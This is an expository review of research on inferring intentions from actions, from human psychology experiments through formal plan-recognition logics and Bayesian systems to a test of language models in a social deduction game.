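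Their explanation resembles Bayesian methods for inferring goals. Any sequence of movements could be somebody's goal, so each one is improbable in advance. A goal such as sorting balls is more probable, so observers prefer it whenever it fits the movements.

If people judge bus passengers the same way, they will recognise a dancer but mistake a bus enthusiast for someone who wants to visit the museum, because his ride is an efficient way to get there. The experiments cannot measure how often people make such mistakes, because the cartoon characters have no real intentions to check people's answers against.

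### Seeing accidents as intentional

The heuristic fails for accidents, which people may be prone to mistake for intentional actions. In experiments that Tidoni, Merritt and colleagues describe in *(Un)intentionality bias in action observation revisited*, Rosset (2008) gave people sentences about actions and asked whether someone had done them on purpose or by accident. Under time pressure, people more often answered "on purpose". Rosset proposed that people assume by default that an action is intentional, and need time and effort to conclude that it is not. Psychologists call this tendency the intentionality bias.

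Moore and Pope (2014) tested this with a video of a finger strapped to a key as it moved downwards. They told participants that either the person had pressed the key or a device had pulled the finger down. The device had pulled the finger every time, but participants more often said that the person had pressed the key. This evidence is narrow because the researchers used a single clip.

In a preregistered study published in 2025, Tidoni and colleagues analysed the answers of 41 people who watched clips of two models, one with a bent finger and the other with a straight one. Participants called the bent finger's movement intentional in 72 percent of trials in the first half of the experiment and 63 percent in the second. For the straight finger, the figures were 25 and 29 percent.

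Response times also count against a general default. For the bent finger, participants answered "intentional" in 0.62 seconds on average and "unintentional" in 0.70 seconds. For the straight finger, "unintentional" was faster, at 0.59 seconds against 0.72 for "intentional". Tidoni and colleagues conclude that people judge whether the posture suits the result, here a button press.

Their study does not refute Rosset's finding, because they used videos instead of sentences and participants could answer only after the movement had ended, when many may already have made up their minds. It also provides little evidence about accuracy. The device did not really work, and an experimenter moved the button while the models moved their fingers in time with it, so neither answer was clearly correct. But the researchers made all the clips this way, so the posture that some participants relied on was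 no guide to who had moved the finger.

Moore and Pope had also reported that people with more schizotypal traits, which include unusual perceptions and beliefs, saw more intention in the finger's movement. Tidoni and colleagues found no such overall link, but in their study people who reported more unusual perceptions called the movement of the straight finger intentional more often and that of the bent finger less often.

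### The side-effect effect

In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe described a company chairman who hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and starts the programme. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally. If the programme helps the environment instead, most say he did not help it intentionally, although he is just as indifferent. This asymmetry is called the side-effect effect.

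Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, repeated the experiment with 198 people. On a scale from 1 to 9, agreement that the chairman had acted intentionally averaged 7.26 for the harm and 3.06 for the help. Under the counterfactual test, the chairman intends neither effect, because he would still want the profits if the environment were going to be harmed or helped anyway.

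The two results are compatible, because people can do something intentionally without intending it, like the man who pumped the poisoned water. People who say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally may still understand that his goal was money. The side-effect effect therefore doesn't show that people mistake his goal, but it does mean that asking people whether an agent acted "intentionally" is a poor way to find out which effect they think the agent wanted.

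Machery (2008) explains the asymmetry by proposing that people call a side effect intentional when the agent accepts it as a drawback of getting what he wants. Harm to the environment is such a drawback, but help is not. Similarly, people say that a customer who pays a dollar extra for a larger drink pays it intentionally, although paying more was not why he ordered it. On this account, people should also say that a passenger travelling to a museum spends his fare intentionally, even though they know he would rather keep it.

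### Dependence on what the agent wants

Quillien and German propose that people call an outcome intentional to the extent that the agent's attitude towards it caused it. The attitude may be a wish for the outcome, a wish to avoid it or indifference. The attitude must cause the outcome in the usual way, by influencing what the agent decides to do.

According to the theories behind this account, people judge causes by imagining how events might have gone differently, and they tend to imagine more normal events. People think a chairman ought to care about the environment, so they imagine one who does. That chairman would have stopped the harmful programme but still started the helpful one. The actual chairman's indifference therefore seems to have caused the harm but not the help.

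The researchers tested this by asking people about causes as well as intentions. In one experiment, Alice is driving to buy a gun to kill Bob with. In one version, she sees him crossing the street and runs him over on purpose, and in the other, she accidentally hits a pedestrian who turns out to be Bob. In another experiment, office workers have brain implants that control the air conditioning. The table gives the average ratings.

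| Case | Scale | "Did it intentionally" | "The agent's attitude caused it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman harms the environment | 1–9 | 7.26 | 7.23 |
| Chairman helps the environment | 1–9 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Alice runs Bob over on purpose | 1–7 | 6.78 | 6.17 |
| Alice runs Bob over by accident | 1–7 | 2.76 | 3.48 |
| Worker asks the implant for cooler air | 1–7 | 5.26 | 5.22 |
| Implant detects the wish by itself | 1–7 | 3.15 | 4.64 |

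The last case fits the requirement about decisions, because the worker's wish cools the room but he never decides to act. Alice's accident shows again why an observer shouldn't confuse goals with intentional actions. She wanted Bob dead and her driving killed him, so someone who inferred her goal from the effect would be right about what she wanted but wrong to think she hit him for that reason.

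Ordinary actions follow the same pattern. In one study, 195 people read 19 sentences such as "Anne was sweating" and "Anne watered her new plants". Half the people rated how intentional each behavior was, and the other half rated how much it depended on whether Anne wanted it to happen. The two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 is the maximum.

### Norms and what they reveal

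Uttich and Lombrozo (2010) offer a rival explanation that is closer to the observer's task. Someone who breaks a norm reveals more about his attitudes than someone who follows it. The chairman's willingness to harm the environment reveals something about him, whereas almost anyone would start a profitable programme that also helped the environment. On this view, people call the harm intentional because they learn more about his mind from it.

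Quillien and German tested the two explanations with a story about a committee of two. Mr A almost always votes yes and Mr B almost always votes no, but today both vote to give a professor new computers. When the request needed both votes, the 133 participants rated Mr B's action as more intentional than Mr A's (5.67 against 5.22 out of 7). When one vote was enough, they rated Mr A's as more intentional (5.39 against 4.83). Yet in both versions they thought Mr B's vote revealed more about what he wanted. How much a vote reveals therefore cannot explain the reversal, which theories of causal judgement had predicted.

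This is good evidence that causal judgements matter, but the story contains no harm and no costly side effect, so it doesn't test Machery's explanation. Causal judgements may explain only part of the chairman case, because the gap between harm and help was 4.2 points for intention and 2.8 for causation.

### Lucky outcomes

Quillien's *Luck and intentional action* (2026) applies the causal account to people who get what they want by luck. In one experiment, 198 people read about a man who hits a bull's-eye or kills his aunt with a rifle. He is either an expert or a poor shot whose hand slips. Averaged over both stories, intention ratings were 6.65 out of 7 for the expert and 5.19 for the poor shot. Causal ratings fell similarly, from 6.56 to 5.35. Luck made less difference when the man killed his aunt.

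The stories make it explicit that both men wanted to hit the target. An observer who inferred this from the shot would be right about both, even if the observer denied that the unskilled marksman hit it intentionally.

Quillien also compares the causal account with two rivals. According to one, people consider whether the agent knew how to produce the outcome; according to the other, they consider whether the action made it more probable. In his test, 142 people read about a girl who wants a green gumball, presses a button and gets one. She either knows what the buttons do or presses one at random, and the machine either works normally or draws by mistake from a container with few green gumballs. People thought she got the gumball more intentionally if she knew what the buttons did and if the machine worked. The mistake also mattered more when she knew what the buttons did. The causal account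 predicts this, because her wish had little influence on the colour if she pressed at random, even when the machine worked. The rivals make no prediction about how the two factors combine.

Another experiment, with 673 people, only partly fits the account. Joan pulls a lever that sends a lethal arrow down one of ten paths at random, hoping to kill Bill, who is on path eight. The arrow takes that path and kills him. People rated the killing at 6.01 for intention but sending the arrow down path eight at only 2.62, although neither happens without the other. Causal ratings showed the same gap. In a harmless version, a woman wins a car by drawing a green ball. People rated winning the car as slightly more intentional than getting the ball, at 2.70 against 2.20, but gave the two nearly identical causal ratings. Quillien accepts that at least part of the difference between means and ends may have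 another source.

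## How do designers combine the heuristic with other rules?

People who hear a woman ask where the museum bus starts will usually guess that she wants to visit the museum. A program that has only the action-effect heuristic can infer only that she wants to know where the bus starts, because that is the effect of being told. It can't apply the heuristic to this goal, because knowing something is not an action. The program also needs a rule that leads from a precondition to the actions it makes possible, such as taking the bus. It can then apply the heuristic again and infer that she wants to be at the museum.

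A program with both rules can keep drawing inferences indefinitely. Being at the museum is a precondition of seeing the paintings, having lunch in the café, meeting a friend there and starting a shift as a guard, and each of these has effects of its own. If every conclusion led to three more, the fifth step would produce 243 candidate goals. The designer therefore has to give the program a way to choose among them.

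### Rating partial plans

Perrault and Allen's program builds plans from both ends. It works forwards from the observed action, using the action-effect rule, the precondition-action rule and a body-action rule, which leads from a step to the larger action that contains it. It also works backwards from expected goals, as a planning program would. It tries to join the two parts, always continuing with the highest-rated possibility.

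The table applies the program's three rating rules to everyday cases.

| The program lowers a plan's rating if | Example |
|---|---|
| a precondition of an action under way is false | A man at a locked door has no key, so he is probably not unlocking it. |
| the agent is unable to perform a later action | The last museum bus has left, so the woman is probably not about to take it. |
| the effects of a later action already hold, or the agent does not want them | The woman is standing in the museum when she asks, so she is probably not planning to ride there. |

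An agent counts as able to perform an action if the action's preconditions are true, if the plan makes them true, or if one further action would. Reductions to a plan's rating are cumulative, so several rules can each lower the rating of an implausible plan.

Incompatible inferences from the same point share its rating, so each of four things the woman might do at the museum starts with a quarter of it. The ratings therefore depend on how finely the designer divides actions. If the designer replaces "seeing the collection" with separate visits to the Greek, Roman and Egyptian rooms, each visit gets a smaller share, even though the woman is no less likely to be there for the collection.

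The rule about effects explains how a hearer can recognise "Do you have the salt?" as a request. Suppose the salt is in front of the hearer and both people can see it. A literal answer would tell the speaker something she already knows, so the hearer gives a lower rating to the plan in which she only wants an answer. But having the salt is a precondition of passing it, and passing it would give the speaker the salt, which she does not yet have. The hearer concludes that she wants him to pass it.

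The same rule can mislead the program when an agent has to undo something temporarily. A man who takes a picture down to paint the wall will have to hang it up again, although it was hanging there when he started. Perrault and Allen acknowledge this problem but do not address it.

Expectations can also change the result. In one example, a speaker enters a room full of job applicants, announces that she wants to know how many can write a certain kind of program, and then asks each applicant if they can write one. In other settings, this question might be a request to write the program. Here the applicants expect a literal question, so a recogniser that gives enough weight to expectations will not treat it as a request.

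The rating rules depend only on how actions relate to their steps, preconditions and effects, so a designer can use them in any domain. For the same reason, they cannot represent that far more people go to a museum to see the collection than to guard it. Perrault and Allen say that a system also needs measures specific to its domain. Sugimoto's logic lets a designer write these measures as preferences.

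### From a precondition to an action

According to the Precondition-Action Rule, an agent who intends to achieve a precondition of an action plausibly intends to perform the action. In Sugimoto's example, a man wants to know where the bus starts. This is usually a generalized intention, something he wants only as a step towards something else. But the term also covers what a person wants for its own sake, so the observer has to consider that he may only want to know where the bus starts.

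In Theorem 14.9, the observer combines two facts about the man with two assumptions. GInt means he has a generalized intention. In this table, ≻ means that the observer finds one state of mind more plausible than another, regardless of what the man prefers.

| | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Fact: he believes that he will take the bus only if he first knows where it starts | Bel(bus ⊃ know) |
| Fact: he wants to know where it starts, for its own sake or as a step | GInt(know) |
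| Assumption: he more plausibly does not want to know this for its own sake | ¬Int(know) ≻ Int(know) |
| Assumption: he more plausibly intends to take the bus than to know where it starts and not take it | Int(bus) ≻ Int(know ∧ ¬bus) |

The observer concludes that the man intends to take the bus and does not want the knowledge for its own sake. The proof works by elimination. Because the model has only two basic sentences, the knowledge could serve only three goals: the knowledge itself, taking the bus, or knowing and not taking the bus. One assumption counts against the man wanting the knowledge for its own sake, and the other favours taking the bus over knowing and not taking it.

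Sugimoto calls the combination "unnatural", but in such a small model it has to represent everyone who wants the information for some other reason. A hotel receptionist may want to know where the bus starts so she can tell guests, and a man may want to know so he can meet his daughter when she arrives to catch it. If the designer adds these purposes to the model, the proof fails unless the designer also ranks them below taking the bus.

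Theorem 14.10 derives the conclusion about the bus from a single assumption, that given the man's generalized intention of knowing where the bus starts, he more plausibly intends to take the bus than not. This assumption is the Precondition-Action Rule applied to one case, so the theorem gives no further reason to believe it. This version is shorter, but a designer would need a similar assumption for every pair of a precondition and an action. The longer version separately states a more general idea that the system can use elsewhere, that people seldom want to know where a bus starts for its own sake.

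As with the theorem about guessing which effect is intended, both conclusions can be false even if everything the observer knows is true.

### Ranked lists of preferences

Sugimoto uses priority to settle conflicts between rules about what is plausible, as he does for conflicts between desires. When a lower-priority preference conflicts with a higher one, the logic removes from the lower one only the comparisons between worlds that cause the conflict.

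Designers can order the rules so that specific ones override general ones, as with the tourists who want to use up their coins. The logic does not determine which rule is more specific, so the designer has to get the order right.

Sugimoto proves that if the preferences at the top of such a list are enough for the observer to believe something, adding preferences below them never removes that belief. A designer can therefore extend the list at the bottom without rechecking those beliefs, but adding a preference at the top can change any of the observer's beliefs.

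### The gun and the bank

The example of a person who gets a gun and goes to a bank tests how a general preference for simple plans interacts with particular knowledge. *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) uses it to explain a method that doesn't chain preconditions and effects. Instead, the designer lists every plan and its steps in advance. Top-level actions, which Kautz calls End events, are not steps of any other action. In this example, they are hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque.

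According to the list of plans, hunters and bank robbers get guns, but this does not imply that anyone who gets a gun is a hunter or a robber. Kautz therefore assumes that the list is complete and that every lower-level action is a step in some plan on it. An observer who sees someone get a gun can then conclude that the person is going hunting or robbing a bank. If the person also goes to a bank, Kautz assumes as few top-level actions as possible. Robbery alone explains both observations, so the observer concludes that the person is robbing a bank.

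The observer can correct this conclusion if he learns for certain that the person is not robbing the bank. The smallest possible number of top-level actions then rises to two, which must be hunting and cashing a cheque. But he may know only that the person loves hunting. This makes hunting more likely without ruling out robbery, and a method that counts top-level actions cannot take it into account. Kautz acknowledges that a major strength of probabilistic methods is that they can represent some plans as more likely than others from the start.

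Sugimoto expresses the same reasoning as preferences. His observer knows that the person intends to get a gun and to go to the bank. The observer also knows that the person intends to get a gun only if he intends to hunt or rob the bank, and intends to go to the bank only if he intends to cash a cheque or rob the bank. By Theorem 14.13, these facts alone imply that the person intends to rob the bank, or intends both to hunt and to cash a cheque.

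For Theorem 14.14, Sugimoto adds that one top-level intention is more plausible than two others. This gives three preferences:

- robbery over hunting with a cheque
- hunting over a cheque with robbery
- a cheque over robbery with hunting

The observer now believes that the person intends to rob the bank, whatever the order of the three preferences. But he doesn't conclude that robbery is the person's only plan, because the preferences compare one plan with two different plans, never with the same plan plus something extra. "Robbery, hunting and a cheque" therefore remains as plausible as any other explanation. Kautz's method excludes it because it contains three top-level actions when one would be enough.

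For Theorem 14.15, Sugimoto supposes that the observer knows the person likes hunting. He adds a preference for hunting over robbery at the top of the list. The observer then believes that the person intends to hunt and also intends to cash a cheque or rob the bank. The new preference alone is enough to support this conclusion, so the preferences below it cannot overturn the conclusion.

They can add to it, but here they do so badly. The table shows which explanations are among the most plausible when one applies Sugimoto's definition of priority to the whole list.

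| The person intends | Simplicity only | Hunting preference added at the top | Same, with the cheque preference moved to second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | yes | no | no |
| Robbery and hunting | yes | yes | no |
| Robbery and a cheque | no | no | no |
| Hunting and a cheque | no | no | yes |
| All three | yes | yes | yes |

When the preferences are listed in Sugimoto's order, both remaining explanations include robbery, so the observer believes that the person intends to hunt and to rob the bank. This is more than the theorem states and surely not what a designer would want. The preference for hunting over robbery does not rank "robbery and hunting" against "hunting and a cheque", because the person hunts in both. Two of the simplicity preferences do rank them, but in opposite directions, and the one that favours robbery comes earlier in the list.

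If the designer moves "a cheque over robbery with hunting" up to second place, the observer concludes that the person intends to hunt and cash a cheque. To exclude robbery as well, the designer must add that these two plans alone are more plausible than all three together. The example has only three top-level actions and four preferences, yet the effect of the preferences' order is hard to predict without working it out.

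### What the designer has to specify

A designer begins with the action model, which describes what actions require, what they bring about and which larger plans they belong to. Kautz's method can recognise only plans that the designer has listed, so it suits stereotyped behaviour. Kautz accepted this limit because chaining preconditions and effects can generate infinitely many plans. Han and Pereira describe other systems that use a planning program instead of a list.

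Han and Pereira's system assembles its model from small pieces, each linking a few intentions, actions or circumstances, and uses only the pieces that fit the situation. In the museum example, such a system could leave out "visiting the exhibition" after closing time. Han and Pereira point out that small pieces are easier to build than one large model and usually take far fewer resources. They add that the selection sometimes leaves only one possible intention, in which case the system has nothing further to calculate.

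The designer must also specify a penalty for each action the agent takes. The system can use Sugimoto's preference for not acting when the effects are already in place both to recognise other people's plans and to avoid pointless actions in its own.

It is harder to specify which alternatives the agent knows about. In a version of Sugimoto's restaurant example, an observer tries to predict where a hungry man will have lunch if he prefers sushi to soba but dislikes crowds. From the man's known beliefs and preferences, the observer can conclude only that he intends to eat sushi if certain conditions hold, such as that he doesn't believe the sushi bar is crowded. To remove these conditions, Sugimoto adds a default assumption that the man believes only what follows from the beliefs the observer has attributed to him. This default is convenient, but it leads the observer to assume that the agent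 lacks any belief the designer forgot to include, such as the traveller's belief that a taxi would reach the museum.

When an action has several effects, the designer may also have to state which ones people commonly want. For example, paying to ride to the museum leaves a person at the museum but without the fare, and people commonly ride there to be at the museum, not to lose the fare.

Finally, the designer has to decide when the system should withhold a conclusion. Kautz's observer accepts only what all the simplest explanations have in common, so after seeing only the gun, he concludes "hunting or robbery". Sugimoto's observer believes only what is true in all the most plausible worlds. Perrault and Allen's program falls back on a literal reading when it has no reason to prefer one further goal over another. For example, a speaker who asks "Do you believe that the train is late?" might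 want the hearer to believe it or not to believe it, so the program takes the question literally.

None of these policies accounts for how harmful a mistake would be. An observer who prefers simple plans needs no more evidence to conclude that someone is about to rob a bank than that he is about to cash a cheque.

### Limits of writing preferences by hand

Sugimoto deliberately keeps his examples small. He explains that larger ones would need many preferences, which are not always easy to understand, and that designers would first have to know much more about regularities in people's preferences.

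The number of preferences can also grow quickly when one agent reasons about another. The hungry man has four ranked preferences: not being hungry, avoiding crowds, sushi over soba, and soba over udon. But an observer's knowledge of them is an unranked set of sentences. To preserve the priorities, Sugimoto splits each preference into cases according to how the higher ones turn out, which doubles the number of cases at each level. The four preferences become 15, and ten would become 1,023. A program can do the conversion, but it then has to reason with all the resulting preferences.

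Sugimoto's recognition examples allow only the basic sentences he lists, and adding a harmless one can break a proof. Suppose a designer wants one model for both bus examples and adds the sentence "he knows where the bus starts" to the museum theorem. The original proof relied on the traveller preferring being at the museum without riding the bus to riding there. His all-else-equal preferences now compare these worlds only if his knowledge of where the bus starts is the same in both. He has to know where it starts to ride it, but he could be at the museum without riding or knowing, and no preference compares those two worlds. The observer can no longer deduce that he intends to be at the museum, because he might be taking the bus only to know where it starts. This is implausible, but the designer has to write further preferences to exclude it.

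Perrault and Allen thought an efficient program would almost certainly skip many of the inferences in their account. It could treat "Can you pass the salt?" as a request straight away. They argued that the full account was still needed to judge whether such shortcuts were correct. Sugimoto's proofs can serve the same purpose. A designer who uses the one-line version of the Precondition-Action Rule can check the longer version to see what the shorter one assumes, such as that nobody asks about the bus on behalf of someone else.

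## How well do systems that infer intentions from actions work?

Only a test on observed behaviour can show whether a system's conclusions are right, because a proof shows only what follows from the designer's assumptions. The test needs true answers to compare with the system's conclusions. Some researchers give people a goal and check whether the system identifies it. Others ask human observers what the agent seems to want and count the system as successful when it agrees with them.

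### Detecting a goal before predicting it

Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka (2013), in *Towards Computational Models of Intention Detection and Intention Prediction*, compare their model with human observers. The action-effect heuristic assumes that the agent intends her action, whereas their model, developed at Bar-Ilan University, first checks whether the behaviour has a goal at all. It has five steps:

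1. Check that the agent is capable of having intentions.
2. Check whether the observed behaviour is directed at a goal.
3. List the end states that the objects lend themselves to, such as a loop hanging on a prong.
4. If the agent's final state is on the list, conclude that it was the goal.
5. If it isn't, treat the behaviour as a failed attempt and predict which listed state the agent was aiming at.

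Step 4 is the action-effect heuristic, limited to effects on a list. The limit helps the model handle accidents. If a man reaches for his coffee and spills it, the spill is not on the list, so the model looks for a goal that he failed to achieve. But if the museum bus breaks down outside the library and a passenger gets off there, the model will infer that she wanted to go to the library.

For step 2, Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka assume that people pursue goals efficiently. After each movement, the model calculates the shortest distance from the starting point to the agent's current position. The score is the proportion of movements that increased this distance. A woman who walks straight to the bus stop scores 1, and one who paces up and down scores about a half. A leaf drifting down a stream also scores 1, so step 1 is still necessary.

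The researchers took their first test from a 1995 experiment by the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff. He showed 18-month-old children an adult handling unfamiliar toys, such as a dumbbell that comes apart. Some children saw the adult pull it apart, while others saw three failed attempts. When given the dumbbell, both groups pulled it apart about equally often. Children who had seen the adult handle it in some other way, or not touch it, had no significant success. The children who saw only failures must have inferred a goal from something other than the effect, because the dumbbell had stayed in one piece.

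Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka recreated two of Meltzoff's five tasks on a grid and wrote the sequences of movements by hand. The table gives the scores from step 2.

| Sequence | Dumbbell | Loop and prong |
|---|---|---|
| Successful action | 1 | 1 |
| Failed attempts | 0.83, 0.92 | 1, 1 |
| Other handling of the toy | 0.83 | 0.78, 0.78, 1 |
| Random movement | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| No movement | 0 | 0 |

The scores distinguish failed attempts from random movement, but they don't reliably distinguish failed attempts from other handling of the toy. The researchers reply that the children sometimes copied the other handling too, so they may have seen a goal in it. That is plausible, but the only examples of aimless movement are then the random sequences, which the researchers added themselves and no child had seen.

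### People in a lobby

The second test used surveillance videos of people in the lobby of a French research institute. In a pilot, the researchers asked viewers to rate how strong a person's intention was, but some gave high ratings to a person who was wandering about, because he clearly intended to pass the time. The researchers therefore asked 12 viewers to write down what each person intended and measured how much the answers varied, expecting viewers to agree more when a person had an obvious goal.

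Across 11 clips, viewers' answers varied less when the model's score was higher (correlation −0.685). This result depends almost entirely on two clips. In one, a person walks straight across the lobby, and in the other, the score is close to zero and viewers disagree most. Without them, the correlation calculated from the published figures is only about −0.08. The score therefore identifies extreme cases, but there is little evidence that it can rank the ones in between.

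It also works badly when a person has several goals in succession. In one clip, a man walks to a cash machine, stands there, walks away and comes back. The whole clip scored 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5 for intentional behaviour. When the researchers divided the clip at points where the trend in the score changed, the periods of walking scored between 0.65 and 0.81. The two periods at the cash machine scored 0.26 and 0.22, although using the machine was presumably why he walked there. The measure uses only his position, so it misses goals that people pursue while standing still.

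### Completing an unfinished movement

For the prediction step, about 140 computer science students in an online experiment first saw nine pairs of shapes and dragged the grey shape in each pair to wherever seemed natural relative to the black one. For example, 96 percent put a triangle on top of a square to make a house. Two weeks later, they saw the grey shape in five of the pairs move part of the way, and dragged it to where they thought another student had intended to put it.

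The researchers compared the students' answers with three rules:

- Choose the place that was most popular in the first part.
- Choose the place nearest to where the shape stopped.
- Choose the place that makes the movement so far most efficient.

The third rule gives each possible goal g a score:

r(g) = shortest distance from the start to g ÷ (distance travelled so far + shortest remaining distance to g)

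Suppose a museum and a library are each 5 kilometres from a woman's home. After walking 3 kilometres, she is 2 kilometres from the museum and 6 from the library. Each place's score is its distance from her home divided by the sum of the distance she has walked and the distance she has left. The museum scores 5 ÷ (3 + 2) = 1, and the library scores 5 ÷ (3 + 6), or about 0.56. Ramírez and Geffner's planner-based method makes a similar comparison but turns it into probabilities.

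Across 14 movements, the efficiency rule matched the students' most common answer 13 times, the nearest-place rule five times and the popularity rule three times. In three of its 13 matches, the efficiency rule gave two or more places the same top score, and in one of those three it ruled out none of the candidates. If these ties count as failures, the efficiency rule still matched 10 times, twice as often as the nearest-place rule.

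The scores rank goals but do not show how confident an observer should be. In one case, two places scored 0.996 and 1.000, but 17 percent of students chose the first and 65 percent chose the second. The rule failed once, when the most common answer was a place missing from the model's list of goals because nobody had chosen it in the first part.

The researchers constructed the movements themselves, so no real student had a goal that participants could get right or wrong. The experiment therefore shows how well the rule predicts people's guesses. Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka tested detection and prediction on separate data, but did not test the action-effect step.

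Their model assumes that the agent's beliefs are true. Persiani and Hellström's later method drops this assumption by inferring beliefs and goals together. In the doctoral thesis *Expressing and Recognizing Intentions*, Persiani (2022) builds on that method and also applies it to speech. One program turns a spoken request into an action and fills in whatever the speaker left out by looking for the most rational plan. These methods still need a designer to specify the preconditions and effects of every action. Five of the thesis's seven papers had no practical implementation on robots.

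### Learning which actions go with which intentions

An observer can also infer intentions without considering effects, by using how often people with a given intention perform a given action. Han and Pereira do this in *Context-dependent Incremental Decision Making scrutinizing the Intentions of Others* with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables that records how the probability of each depends on others. In their three-layer network, circumstances affect intentions, and intentions affect actions. For example, hunger makes a person more likely to intend to look for food, and that intention makes her more likely to open the fridge.

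When a person may have several intentions at once, the network combines their influence on an action:

P(action) = 1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × …

The probability of an action is 1 minus the product of (1 − q) over all the person's intentions, where q is the probability that an intention alone would lead to the action. In one example, an elderly woman looks around the living room for something, and q is 0.9 for a book and 0.7 for a drink. If she wants both, the probability that she will look around is 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.97.

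If the light is on and the television is off, her most probable intention is to find a book, with a probability of 0.71. If she then opens the fridge, finding food becomes the most probable intention, at 0.63. But if the system is also told that she ate half an hour ago and has not had a drink for hours, finding a drink becomes the most probable, at 0.77. A logic program supplies these facts and determines which intentions are considered. For example, it includes finding a weapon only if the burglar alarm is ringing.

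In this system, the links from intentions to actions serve the same purpose as the action-effect heuristic. They can include cases where an action's usual effect is misleading. In *Intention-based Decision Making via Intention Recognition and its Applications*, Han and Pereira adapt Aesop's fable of the fox who praises a crow to make her sing and drop her cheese. Praise typically pleases the hearer, so a crow who relied on the heuristic would conclude that the fox wanted to please her. Their network includes both this intention and the intention to get food, which becomes more probable if the fox is hungry.

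### Tests on Linux commands

These examples use invented probabilities. To test the system on real behaviour, Han and Pereira used records of 56 people at the University of Rochester doing tasks on a Linux computer, such as finding a file with a particular name. The data contain 547 sessions, 19 goals and 43 kinds of command. The experimenters had assigned the goals, so the correct answer for each session was known. Han and Pereira trained the system on all the sessions except one, tested whether it could recognise the goal in the remaining session, and repeated this for every session.

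After each command, the system could name one to four goals, but it made a prediction only when its confidence passed a threshold. In the table, precision is the proportion of its predictions that included the true goal. Recall is the proportion of commands after which it made a correct prediction. Convergence is higher the earlier the system settled on the correct answer.

| Goals named | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Convergence |
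|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 78.6% | 30.8% | 72.2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 84.7% | 46.9% | 79.9% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 87.0% | 51.8% | 82.2% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 88.3% | 61.2% | 82.4% |

When the system could name only one goal, its predictions were usually right, but it gave a correct answer at fewer than a third of the opportunities. That might be acceptable for an assistant that can wait, but one that has to act after the first command would often have no prediction to use.

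Han and Pereira report 14 percent better precision for a single goal than the best earlier method on the same data. For each row of results, they chose the threshold that worked best on the test sessions, so the system would probably do somewhat worse on new users. Earlier researchers chose their thresholds the same way, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute figures.

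Some users typed wrong commands because they did not know Linux well, which would mislead an observer who relied on the action-effect heuristic. A system that learns from frequencies can still infer these users' goals if enough people make the same mistake. For example, when beginners often use a certain wrong command to try to find a file, that command becomes evidence of that goal. The system can do this without representing anybody's beliefs, but it can't recognise a mistake that nobody has made before.

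### Strategies, changed intentions and several intentions at once

The Linux users kept one goal throughout a session. Han and Pereira studied changes of intention, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gains more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both gain more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

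The system had to recognise which of seven strategies a simulated player was using. For example, one strategy always defects, and another, tit for tat, copies the opponent's previous move. Players made the wrong move 5 percent of the time. When players kept the same strategy and the confidence threshold was high enough, precision and convergence were both above 90 percent.

The system could not have recognised a player's strategy from the effects of a single move. A player who always cooperates and one who plays tit for tat both cooperate after the other player cooperates, with the same effects. They differ in how they respond to defection, so the system learned what each strategy does after each possible result of the previous round. But a strategy is a way of acting, and recognising one is different from inferring what an agent wants to bring about.

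In a further test, each player could switch strategies after ten rounds by copying another player. Precision rose by about 5 percent when the system's input included the possibility of copying and how the two players' payoffs compared, and by about 15 percent when it also included the other player's strategy.

These gains are less impressive than they seem, because the context almost gave the answer away. If the other player was ahead by d points, the probability of copying was

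1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

All payoffs were multiples of five, so any lead was at least 5 points and made the probability of copying at least 0.993. A system given the payoffs could therefore infer with near certainty whether the player had switched and, if also given the other strategy, which one the player was now using.

Everyday context is rarely this informative. In one of Han and Pereira's examples, an elderly man who plans to go fishing hears that it will rain. Whether he changes his mind depends on whether he heard it from the weather forecast or from his three-year-old granddaughter, so an observer has to estimate how much the news will influence him. The game also leaves out people who give up an intention without adopting a new one, because every player always has a strategy.

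The system can represent several intentions at once by giving each its own variable. If two intentions exclude each other, for example because there isn't time for both, the designer combines them into one variable that can take only one value at a time. This works only if the two are completely incompatible, so it doesn't suit a case where visiting the museum makes a visit to the library on the same afternoon less likely but not impossible. Han and Pereira did not test the system on people with several goals, and suggested collecting new data by giving users more than one task at a time.

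### Language models in a spy game

A language model learns from text, so its designer doesn't have to write down the effects of actions or count how often people perform them. In *Inferring Latent Intentions*, Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models can infer the intentions behind other players' behaviour. They call this task attributional natural language inference and divide it into two stages. The model first chooses the intention that best explains what it has observed (the abductive stage), then works out what follows from the observations and that intention together (the deductive stage).

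In one example, a company is about to be taken over, but its chief executive cancels the final meeting and news reports say that the board has talked to another bidder. The model infers that the company wants to start a bidding war, and then concludes that the buyer should make a slightly better offer with a deadline. The immediate effect of cancelling the meeting is a delay, which could also allow more time for checks, but the talks with another bidder make a bidding war the better explanation.

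The experiment used a game with six players, all language models. Five players, the citizens, receive the same secret word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, receives a different one, such as "apple". Each player sees only its own word, so no player knows at first whether it is the spy. The players describe their words without lying and then vote to eliminate a player. The citizens win if they eliminate the spy. The spy wins if it survives until only two players remain or if the vote is tied three times in a row.

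Quan and colleagues compared three kinds of player. The first based its own description or vote directly on the other players' descriptions. The second inferred who the spy was before describing or voting. The third did the same, but used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical arguments, to test whether the other players' descriptions fitted particular words.

| Kind of player | Games won as the spy |
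|---|---|
| No inference about roles | 9.58% |
| Infers roles first | 13.75% |
| Infers roles with a theorem prover | 17.08% |

Each kind of player played 240 games, and the percentages correspond to 23, 33 and 41 wins. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. Each kind of player faced citizens of only the other two kinds, so the weakest players faced stronger opponents on average than the strongest players did, which exaggerates the differences between them. In a separate contest, all the spies faced citizens run by the same model, GPT-4o-mini. Players with the theorem prover again won most often, but each won only 4 to 10 of its 30 games.

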